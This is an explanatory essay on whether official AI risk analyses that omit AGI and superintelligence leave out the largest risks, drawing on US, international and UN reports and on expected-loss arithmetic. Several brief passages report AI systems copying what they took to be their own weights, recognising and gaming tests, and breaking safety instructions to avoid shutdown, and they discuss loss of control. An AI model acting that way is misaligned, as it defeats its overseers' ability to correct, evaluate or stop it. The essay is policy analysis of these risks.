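# Does leaving AGI and superintelligence out of near-term AI analysis leave out the largest risks?

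## What does it mean to leave AGI and superintelligence out of an analysis?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match or exceed humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all of them. Several companies have stated that they intend to build AGI. Many government-commissioned analyses of AI nonetheless cover only systems that already exist or that the analysts expect within a few years, and include little or nothing about AGI or superintelligence. Critics argue that this omits the scenarios in which AI could do the most damage. Defenders respond that a narrow analysis rests on firmer evidence and gives officials something they can act on. The two sides often mean different things by the same terms, especially "near-term".

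### The terms

Most current policy writing concerns general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. ChatGPT, for example, can draft a letter, correct a computer program and explain a tax form. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one task or a few similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. General-purpose AI need not be AGI, because a system can attempt almost any task and still do many of them worse than a competent person.

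The threshold for AGI is less settled. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses human performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists several other definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Another definition uses a purely financial threshold of $100 billion in profits. METR itself uses the term for AI that could do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months. An example would be a single system that could take a lawsuit from filing to judgment and also run a drug-discovery programme, each as well as specialists do. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a five-level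 scale in 2023 and classed ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI". An analysis that leaves out AGI would therefore leave out ChatGPT if it used the DeepMind scale, but only systems that do not yet exist if it used METR's definition.

The usual definition of superintelligence, which Wikipedia quotes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. IEEE's *Hyper Intelligence* points out that the words "virtually all" are meant to exclude systems that excel in only one domain. The chess program Fritz, for example, plays far better than people but can do nothing else. A system that outdid the best physicists, generals and negotiators at their own work would qualify. Campaigners sometimes use a less demanding definition. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which announces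 a statement against building superintelligence, Hardin (2026) requires only that the AI outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

Bostrom (2002) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would count, and so would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overturn, even though people survived it.

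Misalignment can be mundane. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game, and the coin was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned an aim that nobody intended. Loss of control is a more serious condition in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. For example, an AI agent with access to cloud computing might copy itself to other servers and keep running after its operators try to shut it down. In one laboratory study, a model did copy files that researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for a real loss of control.

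Definitions of loss of control differ in a way that affects what an analysis should cover. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares the two best-known. Under the European Union's code of practice, loss of control means that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which might be temporary. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, there must be no clear path to regaining control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, reviewed the wider literature and found no agreed meaning. Some writers tie the idea to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues propose a scale that runs from "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, through "bounded"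 loss of control, which people could contain at great cost, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and includes human extinction. If loss of control requires superintelligence, an analysis that excludes superintelligence has no reason to mention it, but under Russell's definition such an analysis might have good reason to.

### What "near-term" measures

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) showed that researchers were using "near-term" to refer to at least four things: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its impacts reach, how certain the issue is, and how extreme it is. Sometimes a single definition switches between them. For example, a 2017 guide to AI policy work cited in the paper defines near-term issues by timing, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or much more, once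 AI is far more advanced.

Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, counts six dimensions, adding chronology itself, feasibility and urgency to much the same list. The paper defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or is under active development with a clear path to deployment, long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI as anything in between. Others have since adopted these definitions. Baum acknowledges that the near-term definition is based on feasibility and the long-term one on capability, so the categories may not follow chronological order.

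AI that is near-term by capability and by certainty could still have effects three decades from now. The United States built the B-52H bomber in the 1960s and plans to fly it through the 2050s. Baum imagines the Air Force fitting it with today's targeting algorithms and leaving them there, much as some American nuclear systems still ran on 1970s floppy disks in 2016. AGI could be the reverse case. Baum's definition makes it long-term AI whenever it comes, but some of the researchers whose forecasts Baum collected expected it quite soon.

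Near-term AI could also have extreme effects. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow the idea of a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could push the combatants towards weapons of mass destruction. They suggest that existing AI can also be a risk factor, for instance by fuelling an arms race between states that discourages cooperation and safety precautions. They describe causal pathways but give no probabilities, so this remains a hypothesis. Still, it shows that an analyst can consider only today's systems without assuming that their consequences will be mild.

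### Five ways to leave AGI out

Every analysis leaves some topics out, and these are not always about the far future. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. How an analyst excludes AGI matters because the method determines what else is excluded with it and what would lead the analyst to include it again.

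An analysis may leave out AGI because of its **planning horizon**. If a ministry asks for an assessment of AI up to 2030, leaving AGI out assumes that it will arrive after 2030, even if nobody wrote that forecast down. If the forecast moves to 2030 or earlier, AGI comes back into scope with no change to the terms of reference. A horizon is also ambiguous, because it may limit either the systems under study or the effects.

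An analysis can be limited by capability, for example to "existing systems" or "narrow AI". Such a limit excludes AGI even if the analyst expects it next year, and it may exclude other risks too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats loss of control and significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as risks inherent to advanced general-purpose capabilities, and not to narrow AI. An analyst who accepts that view and studies only narrow AI excludes both risks entirely. A limit to today's general-purpose models excludes less, since it keeps weapons misuse and whatever early signs of loss of control those models show.

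**Legal mandate.** Officials often write about the topics a statute or a minister assigns them. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress that September, would have the Secretary of Energy set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, developers would submit systems for loss-of-control testing before deployment, and the results would inform possible rules explicitly for artificial superintelligence. By contrast, officials with a mandate to study AI in consumer lending have no authority to discuss AGI, even if they privately think it the greater danger.

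An analysis can exclude AGI by setting a **standard of evidence** that claims about AGI can't meet. For example, AGI is excluded if the analysis covers only harms that have already occurred. For risks from future capabilities, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also accepts modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Even people who work on extreme risks set such limits. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study of loss of control because of its "uncertain nature", and they decline to estimate how likely any of their scenarios is. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) say that part of the wider dispute arises because some researchers see the failures of present systems as small-scale proof of what could go wrong with advanced ones, while others think that extrapolation is unwarranted.

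An analysis can leave out AGI through an **unstated modelling assumption**, which is the hardest kind of omission to spot because the word AGI need not appear anywhere. Economists disagree about what AI will do to jobs partly because they make different assumptions about whether it will eventually perform nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than people. For example, a finance ministry's model might assume the historical pattern, in which machines take over some tasks, productivity rises, and demand grows for other tasks that only humans can do. The model then guarantees that there will be work for humans. With AGI, that work might run out, so the model cannot show AGI's effects whatever numbers the ministry enters. The published forecast will still have a high case and a low case, and readers could easily assume that these span the full range of possibilities.

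### The two positions

Critics of the narrow scope point to the stakes. Some experts give credence to outcomes as bad as human extinction, which would leave no one to learn from the mistake. A government that waits for the first unmistakable case may act too late, because preparation could take years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that managing loss of control could need substantial work in advance, despite the uncertainty. Companies are already openly trying to build AGI and superintelligence, and Hardin reports that leading experts believe superintelligence is less than ten years away. Critics also argue that a minister who reads a long official report on the risks of AI and finds nothing on AGI will quite reasonably conclude that the experts looked and found little to worry about.

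Defenders of leaving AGI out argue that analysts know too little about it to give advice readers can use. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem we can't work on productively because we have never set foot there. Analysts of AGI have to guess how the system will be designed, who will run it and which laws will be in force, and a wrong guess about any of these can spoil their advice. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, an essay from the University of Cambridge, favours preparing for extreme risks but concedes that their abstract nature makes it hard to know how they should guide decisions now. Present harms, by contrast, have victims, data and sometimes remedies. Acting too early on a guess can also entrench measures that do not work. Baum observes that the rules and agencies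 governments set up for today's AI may well still be in place when more advanced systems arrive. Defenders can therefore reasonably claim to be preparing for AGI without predicting it.

### Three claims that get confused

People on both sides tend to conflate three claims. The first is that AGI scenarios carry most of the expected harm from AI (the damage from each possible outcome, weighted by its probability). The second is that analysing those scenarios now would lead to better decisions. The third is that a particular report, given its remit and readers, ought to cover them.

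None of these follows from the others. In his remark about Mars, Ng disputes the usefulness of studying AGI, and a person could agree with him while believing that AGI is the greatest danger humanity faces. Someone else might think AGI catastrophe improbable enough to rank below other AI risks and still want a study of it, because studies are cheap. A person could also accept that the risk is large and useful to study, yet leave AGI out of a report on hospital procurement, provided somebody else has the job of studying it. A duty to study AGI can also exist without the other two. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy would have to consider superintelligence even if its staff thought the risk small.

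In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing survey data in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone judge that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the problem today. Etzioni's survey data covered only when superhuman AI might arrive, so it did not address that disagreement.

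The claims need different evidence. The claim about size needs probabilities and some measure of harm. The claim about usefulness depends on whether work done now will still apply to later systems and later politics. Stix and Maas discuss the view that it would be better to wait until things are clearer. They suspect, without survey evidence, that few people hold this view firmly and that current policy work may stay useful for longer than sceptics assume. The claim about duty depends on who will read the document, what they have the power to decide, and whether anyone else is covering the subject. A transport department's ten-year plan and a national register of catastrophic risks could be based on the same beliefs about AGI, yet only the register might need a chapter on it.

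## Which official analyses have left AGI out, and why?

### Two American reports from before ChatGPT

The Obama administration set out its view of AI in October 2016 in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the technology committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies. The report discussed superintelligence, describing the idea that an AI might design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until people lost control of their future or died out. It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

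The committee gave two reasons. First, it agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. The covering letter from two White House officials called human-level machines "very unlikely" within 20 years. Second, it argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI, and fund some research on longer-term capabilities.

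The committee worded its forecast more confidently than its own evidence supports. According to one footnote, expert estimates of when AGI will arrive range from 2030 to centuries from now. The committee also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, four years after the covering letter's 20-year period ends. Someone who gives even odds by 2040 can call arrival before 2036 "very unlikely" only by assigning nearly all of that probability to the last four years. In another footnote, the committee cites a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than coin flips. The committee noted that early AI researchers were too optimistic, as when Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade (it took 40 years). But if long-range forecasts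 are that poor, a confident forecast that AGI will not arrive within 20 years is suspect too.

The argument about policy is stronger, because it does not depend on a date. If officials would act the same way whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified, leaving it out does no harm. That is true of some policies, such as testing self-driving cars, which is worthwhile whatever one thinks of AGI. But some of the 161 responses to the White House's public consultation proposed work that makes much more sense if the fears are justified. These responses appear in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford wanted research on how to stop an algorithm from having an incentive to resist human interference. MIRI's Andrew Critch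 wanted a theory of superintelligent machines before anybody ran one, even in testing. A government that considered the fears baseless would have little reason to pay for either. The committee partly met this point by advising the government to fund long-term research, and its two policies were "almost exactly the same" mainly because it had already included this precaution.

Most of the organised profession agreed with the committee. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, argued that without a quantifiable risk, officials should avoid alarming language. Even MIRI called the result "very promising", since the government had at least acknowledged the discussion and recommended research. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard dissented in *White House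 OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). He objected to the comparison of AI's promise with that of mobile computing, and speculated that officials knew better but did not want to alarm the public.

The committee also planned for the possibility that it was wrong. It recommended that a subcommittee monitor AI and report to senior officials on milestones, that the government watch progress abroad, and that companies say when milestones were near. President Obama likewise told *Wired* that it would be prudent to think about benchmarks that could show that general intelligence was approaching.

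Researchers at the White House workshops had suggested signs to look for, including a robot that could do the full range of housecleaning as well as a person, and a single method that worked across areas that had each needed their own. Another was transfer learning, in which a system trained to translate English into Spanish would use what it had learned to pick up Chinese-to-French translation, or writing poetry in Russian, much more quickly. Much of this has happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most leading general-purpose models now use one design, the transformer, and a single chatbot can translate and write poems in many languages. Even if these systems are not AGI, the tests the White House published gave officials grounds to reopen the question long before the 20 years were up.

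JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) followed three months later. JASON is a panel of scientists that advises the US government. The Defense Department's research office commissioned the report and specifically asked about AGI. The office argued that AI systems worked well in tidy, narrow settings but badly in the uncertain ones that matter in war, and that the remedy was a science of general intelligence. It asked whether the necessary breakthroughs had occurred. JASON answered that, in general, they had not, because progress was still coming one domain at a time. It advised the department to keep its AGI research "modest" and to put more into AI that assists people.

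JASON was blunter about catastrophe, writing that the "existential threats" attributed to AI "seem at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. In support, it quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers who had considered the period up to 2030 and found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat. Like Etzioni's survey data, the panel's finding about the next 14 years does not refute warnings that give no date for the threat.

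Part of the dismissal also concerned something other than AGI as METR and others now define it. JASON described AGI as the ability to perform any intellectual task a person can, but it also tied the term to long-term goals and intent. It said that existing weapons were not even a small step towards a machine that sets its own goals. In a summary of the report, the Federation of American Scientists (2017) went further and wrote that "sentient machines" were far off and might always be fiction. An AI would not need to be sentient or choose its own goals to run a lawsuit from filing to judgment.

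JASON's technical forecast has proved poor. It expected that the breakthroughs of the time, above all deep learning, might affect AGI "only modestly", but deep learning became the basis of today's general-purpose AI. JASON's own findings contained some evidence that such forecasts are difficult. It observed that the boundary between AI and AGI kept moving, and that computers had just mastered Go, a game long thought to require general intelligence. JASON concluded that success at a single task is not AGI, but one can equally conclude that experts are bad at predicting which tasks will require it.

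JASON's engineering advice has aged much better. An open letter on AI signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had prompted the Defense Department to ask whether people could trust AI agents to do what they were supposed to do. JASON replied that methods for verifying this were immature, and that deep neural networks failed in ways people had very little intuition for. The panel dismissed the threat from AGI, but it identified one of the problems that worry people who take that threat seriously.

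### An exclusion inside a budget forecast

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, left out large effects of AI by assuming a small one. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) report in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that CBO's 2026 baseline assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage point a year to the growth of total factor productivity in businesses outside farming over the coming decade. (Elmendorf directed CBO from 2009 to 2015.) Total factor productivity measures how much is produced from given amounts of labour and capital. After ten years, the assumed increase would make it about 1% higher than it would otherwise have been. CBO's long-term projections run to 2056, but it has published no figure for AI's contribution after the first decade.

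This excludes AGI without mentioning it, since an economy in which AI could do nearly all office work, and firms used it, would look very different from one with an extra 1% of productivity. A baseline is also poorly suited to such a possibility, because Congress needs one central projection for judging the cost of a bill, and an outcome that the forecasters consider unlikely barely changes that projection. CBO does publish separate estimates of how faster productivity growth would affect the budget. Dynan and colleagues used them to build four scenarios for the next 30 years, each showing effects of AI beyond what CBO already assumes.

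| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39% of GDP lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 49% of GDP lower |
| Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | About 49% of GDP lower |
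| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 49% of GDP lower |

In the baseline, federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Leaving out large effects of AI therefore makes the debt look worse than it does in any of these scenarios. Most of the improvement comes from spending growing more slowly than the economy. Retirees' existing pensions, for example, rise with prices rather than wages. Dynan and colleagues warn that the gain may be partly illusory, because lawmakers have usually kept much of the budget roughly stable as a share of GDP.

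In the scenario where AI eliminates jobs and new ones appear, about 3 million people are out of work or have left the labour force because of AI at any given time. By comparison, competition from Chinese imports eliminated between 1.5 and 2 million US manufacturing jobs from 2000 to 2007. In the scenario where the gains go to owners of capital, GDP is 35% higher after three decades, but people who keep their jobs see no rise in income and those who lose them presumably become poorer. Debt falls no further than it does with half the extra growth, because the owners' new income is taxed at an assumed rate of 15%. If high earners' wages shared in the gains, at an average tax rate of 25.9%, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP.

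Even so, these scenarios stop well short of AGI's possible effects. In the most disruptive one, employment after 30 years is about 6% lower than it would otherwise have been. The authors assign no probabilities and set aside national security and the regulation of AI. They also leave out the possibility that AI has only small effects. Their work widens the range of outcomes that budget officials might consider, but it doesn't include a future in which AI replaces most labour.

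### Two assessments that go further

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no separate chapter on AGI, but it covers AGI through scenarios for 2030 that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) developed with the report's writers. In the slowest scenario, progress stalls, and AI in 2030 can still do little without detailed help from people. In the next, AI becomes a useful assistant. In the third, it can do many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month. In the fastest, it matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad strategic goals on its own, although robots still lag behind. That system would meet the report's definition of AGI.

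Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and find little agreement among experts on which is most likely. For one route to the fastest scenario, they give estimates from a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction. Neither group thought this the most likely outcome, but a 20% chance is too large to leave out of a plan.

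In February, the experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but warned that models had become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed before release. The experts' judgement depends partly on evaluations that they trust less than they did a year earlier.

In 2016, the White House committee set superintelligence aside because it thought the subject too speculative to be the main driver of policy. Bengio and colleagues concentrated on frontier risks for almost the opposite reason, that scientific understanding is thinnest there and what they call the "evidence dilemma" is therefore most acute. The White House was also recommending policies to federal agencies, whereas the international report recommends none, so its writers can include an uncertain scenario without telling anyone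 to spend money on it. The report's scenarios end in 2030, however, so they would not cover an AGI that arrived in 2034. Its writers say that capabilities after 2030 are even harder to forecast.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), released in July by a panel of 40 scientists, concentrates on general-purpose systems already in wide use. It mentions AGI and superintelligence only in passing, when it explains how the meaning of "AI" has shifted. It discusses the problem of control in relation to AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act towards a goal. The panel found that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also found no scientific guarantee that agents will obey instructions, and growing evidence of cases in which they do not. In laboratory tests, some AI systems have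 broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Without saying when AGI will arrive, the panel warns that the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

The panel's most definite exclusion is military AI rather than AGI. The UN General Assembly, which created the panel in 2025, confined it to non-military AI. The panel can therefore study a bank's loss of control over an AI agent, but not an army's loss of control over the same agent. The restriction also largely prevents it from studying the arms race that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest could make a catastrophe more likely. The limit came from governments, not from a judgment that military AI was unimportant or the evidence poor, so better evidence would not remove it.

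The agreement between these two assessments is more like one well-reviewed opinion than two separate findings, because they share some contributors. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned publicly about AI catastrophe, chairs the international report and co-chairs the UN panel, and at least two other scientists worked on both. Still, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the international report, and the UN panel describes its report as a broad consensus among its members.

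### The legal version of the charge

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argued against narrow rules in "Algorithmic Black Swans" (*Washington University Law Review*, 2024). A black swan here is a rare event with catastrophic consequences. Kolt argues that lawmakers have a duty to address biased lending algorithms and invasions of privacy, and also broader, longer-term dangers, as they do in public health and finance. The companies that build AI will not do this for them, because they do not pay for harm that spreads across a whole society. Kolt's two main examples of rules aimed mostly at immediate risks were the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document from 2022.

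Kolt's examples of large-scale harm include AI systems that manipulate what people read and destabilise political institutions. Systems much less capable than AGI might do that, so the complaint does not depend on AGI and is harder to dismiss with a forecast that AGI is far away.

It is now out of date as a description of European law. Before passing the AI Act in 2024, legislators added duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues note that the Act's term "systemic risk" refers to "risks of large-scale harm", and the code of practice that accompanies the Act explicitly covers loss of control. In the United States, a California law from September 2025 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would bring superintelligence into federal evaluation,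 but as a bill it imposes no duties.

Part of Kolt's argument still holds after these changes. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That could cover the release of a pathogen with a model's help, but not a gradual loss of trust in elections spread over ten years and several companies' products. Bengio and colleagues also found early in 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, so the incentives that worried Kolt remain.

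### Who left AGI out, and on what grounds

These documents count against the explanation that timid officials suppress what scientists tell them. In 2017 the officials asked about AGI, and the scientists told them not to give it much weight. In 2016 the White House sided with the main professional association of AI researchers. If leaving AGI out was a mistake in those cases, experts were partly responsible. But a handful of American and international documents cannot show how often governments leave AGI out, or why other governments do.

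The reasons for leaving AGI out also differ in what could overturn them. New evidence about AI's progress could overturn the forecasts of 2016 and 2017, and the White House listed some of the evidence to watch for. CBO can raise its productivity figure when it next updates its baseline, but a higher figure still wouldn't show who loses a job or whether people can control the systems. Only governments can lift the restriction on the UN panel. Arguing that AGI will arrive soon therefore addresses only some of these reasons.

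None of these bodies argued that an AGI catastrophe would do little harm. The White House committee, which gave superintelligence the least weight in policy, accepted that the worst outcome described by the idea's proponents was human extinction. But it thought the danger was remote and that preparing for it would change little. It therefore disagreed with the critics about how likely the danger was and how useful preparation would be. Whether a remote danger can still outweigh nearer ones depends on the product of those two factors.

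## How can a scenario that was left out carry most of the risk?

An unlikely danger can account for most of the expected harm if it is bad enough, and simple arithmetic shows how unlikely it would have to be before officials could ignore it.

### The break-even probability

Expected loss adds up the harm of every possible outcome, weighted by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of an accident that kills 50 people counts as five deaths. Anyone who limits the scope of an analysis splits this sum in two:

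Expected loss = loss from included scenarios + loss from excluded scenarios

Readers see only the first part. If the analyst has left out a single event with probability p and harm H, the second part is p × H. The two parts are equal when p reaches the break-even probability:

p* = (expected loss from included scenarios) / H

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an analysis covers AI harms expected to cause 100,000 deaths over ten years, but leaves out a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. The expected deaths from each are equal if the probability of the catastrophe is 100,000 divided by 8 billion, which is 0.00125%, or 1 in 80,000. If the catastrophe is more likely than that, the analysis leaves out most of the expected deaths.

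| Probability of the catastrophe over the decade | Expected deaths from it | Share of all expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | 7% |
| 0.00125% (break-even) | 100,000 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 89% |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 99% |
| 1% | 80 million | 99.9% |

Many of the harms AI does now are not deaths, so including them in the total requires some way to weigh, for example, a family wrongly refused a mortgage against a life. But even if such harms raised the included total a hundredfold, to the equivalent of 10 million deaths, the break-even probability would be only 0.125%. That probability depends just as much on the size of the excluded event. If the worst AGI could do were to kill 8 million people, the probability of that event would have to exceed 1.25% to outweigh the original 100,000 deaths.

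A scenario needs more than a non-zero probability to carry most of the risk. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of the reasons people give for not worrying about AI, responds to the claim that superintelligence is centuries away partly by pointing to a "non-zero possibility" that it comes sooner. A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is also above zero, but in the example it would leave 93% of the expected deaths inside the analysis.

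### If the assumption is wrong

Analysts who leave out AGI seldom claim that a catastrophe is impossible. More often they assume that AGI will not arrive before the planning horizon ends, and under that assumption they have no AGI catastrophe to report. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why readers should not take such a result at face value. They worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and were writing at a time when some people feared that new particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. Their formula is:

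P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety assessment can give only the probability of a catastrophe if the assessment's argument is sound. This is written P(X|A), where X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound. But people who might be killed need to know P(X), the probability of the catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound.

Suppose an assessment puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure. The assumed chance of a flawed argument matches the low end of an estimate cited by Ord and colleagues, that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

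Now let A be the assumption that no AGI arrives within the planning horizon. Suppose there is a 10% chance that A is wrong, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is. Even if there is no risk when A holds, the overall risk is 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. With 8 billion lives at stake, that is 40 million expected deaths, 400 times the near-term total in the example. These inputs are also illustrative, but someone who calls AGI "very unlikely", as two White House officials did in 2016, might well mean a chance of 5% or 10%.

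If AGI would bring a 5% chance of catastrophe, the excluded risk falls below break-even only when the chance of AGI within the horizon is under 0.025%, or one in 4,000. It is hard to see what evidence about a new technology could justify so much confidence that AGI won't arrive by then.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy record a common objection that an AI catastrophe requires many things to go wrong in turn, so any one of them going right would prevent it. Requiring more steps does lower P(X|not A). But suppose that, after AGI arrived, ten further things had to go wrong, each with an independent 50% chance. The chance of catastrophe given AGI would be about 0.1%, and multiplying by the 10% chance of AGI gives 0.01%, still eight times break-even. If each step had only a 20% chance, the risk would be far below break-even. Judging the objection therefore requires an estimate of how likely each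 step is, as well as the number of steps.

Applying the formula to AGI extends it slightly beyond its original use, because Ord and colleagues were mostly concerned with hidden mistakes, such as a slip in a long calculation, whereas an analyst may state openly that AGI is out of scope. But their account of error also covers scope. Someone predicting an asteroid's path has to decide whether to consider only the asteroid and the Earth or to include the Sun and the other planets, and the wrong choice will make the prediction wrong even if every calculation is correct.

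The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the fishermen.

The least certain number in the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the assumption fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it was for particle accelerators, and there is no known value to check the 5% in the AGI example against. When the published risk is zero or close to it, allowing for error can raise it but has little or no room to lower it.

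A better defence is to combine several independent arguments. Physicists who defended the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would evaporate at once. They also argued that if black holes did not evaporate, the ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. The second argument gives a reason to expect safety even if the first is wrong. A defender of leaving out AGI could similarly argue that AGI probably will not arrive by 2035, that its developers would probably notice dangerous behaviour in testing, and that if they missed the behaviour, they could probably still shut the system down. Together, these arguments would be much stronger than the first alone, provided they did not all fail for the same reason. But an analyst can't make the second and third arguments without discussing AGI.

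### Counting only people alive now

Much writing on existential risk relies on the huge number of people who might live in the future, and many readers don't accept that reasoning. The example above counts only the 8 billion people alive today. Economists and philosophers have also reached large numbers without counting future people.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value of a statistical life that US agencies already use when they write safety rules, about $10 million. Agencies base such figures on what people pay to avoid small risks. For example, people who typically pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying value a life at $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the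 United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

The amount people should spend on reducing a risk differs from what they would pay to remove it, because the spending may not work. In Jones's model, society gives up some of its income for several years to reduce a one-time risk of extinction at the end of that period. The best amount depends on the product of three quantities: how much the risk falls in response to spending, how large the risk is, and how much people value the rest of their lives compared with a year's consumption. In the cautious case Jones tries first, 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, the risk is 1%, and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

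In the main version, the risk is 1% over ten years. Unlimited spending could remove only half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

Jones knows that these inputs are guesses, so he ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including risks between zero and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, and zero in 33%. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. The simulations show how the answer varies with the inputs, but not whether the inputs are right. An average over risks of up to 2% doesn't help someone who thinks the risk is one in a million.

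Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies use for regulations to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume it would make a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people 0.1 percentage points less likely.

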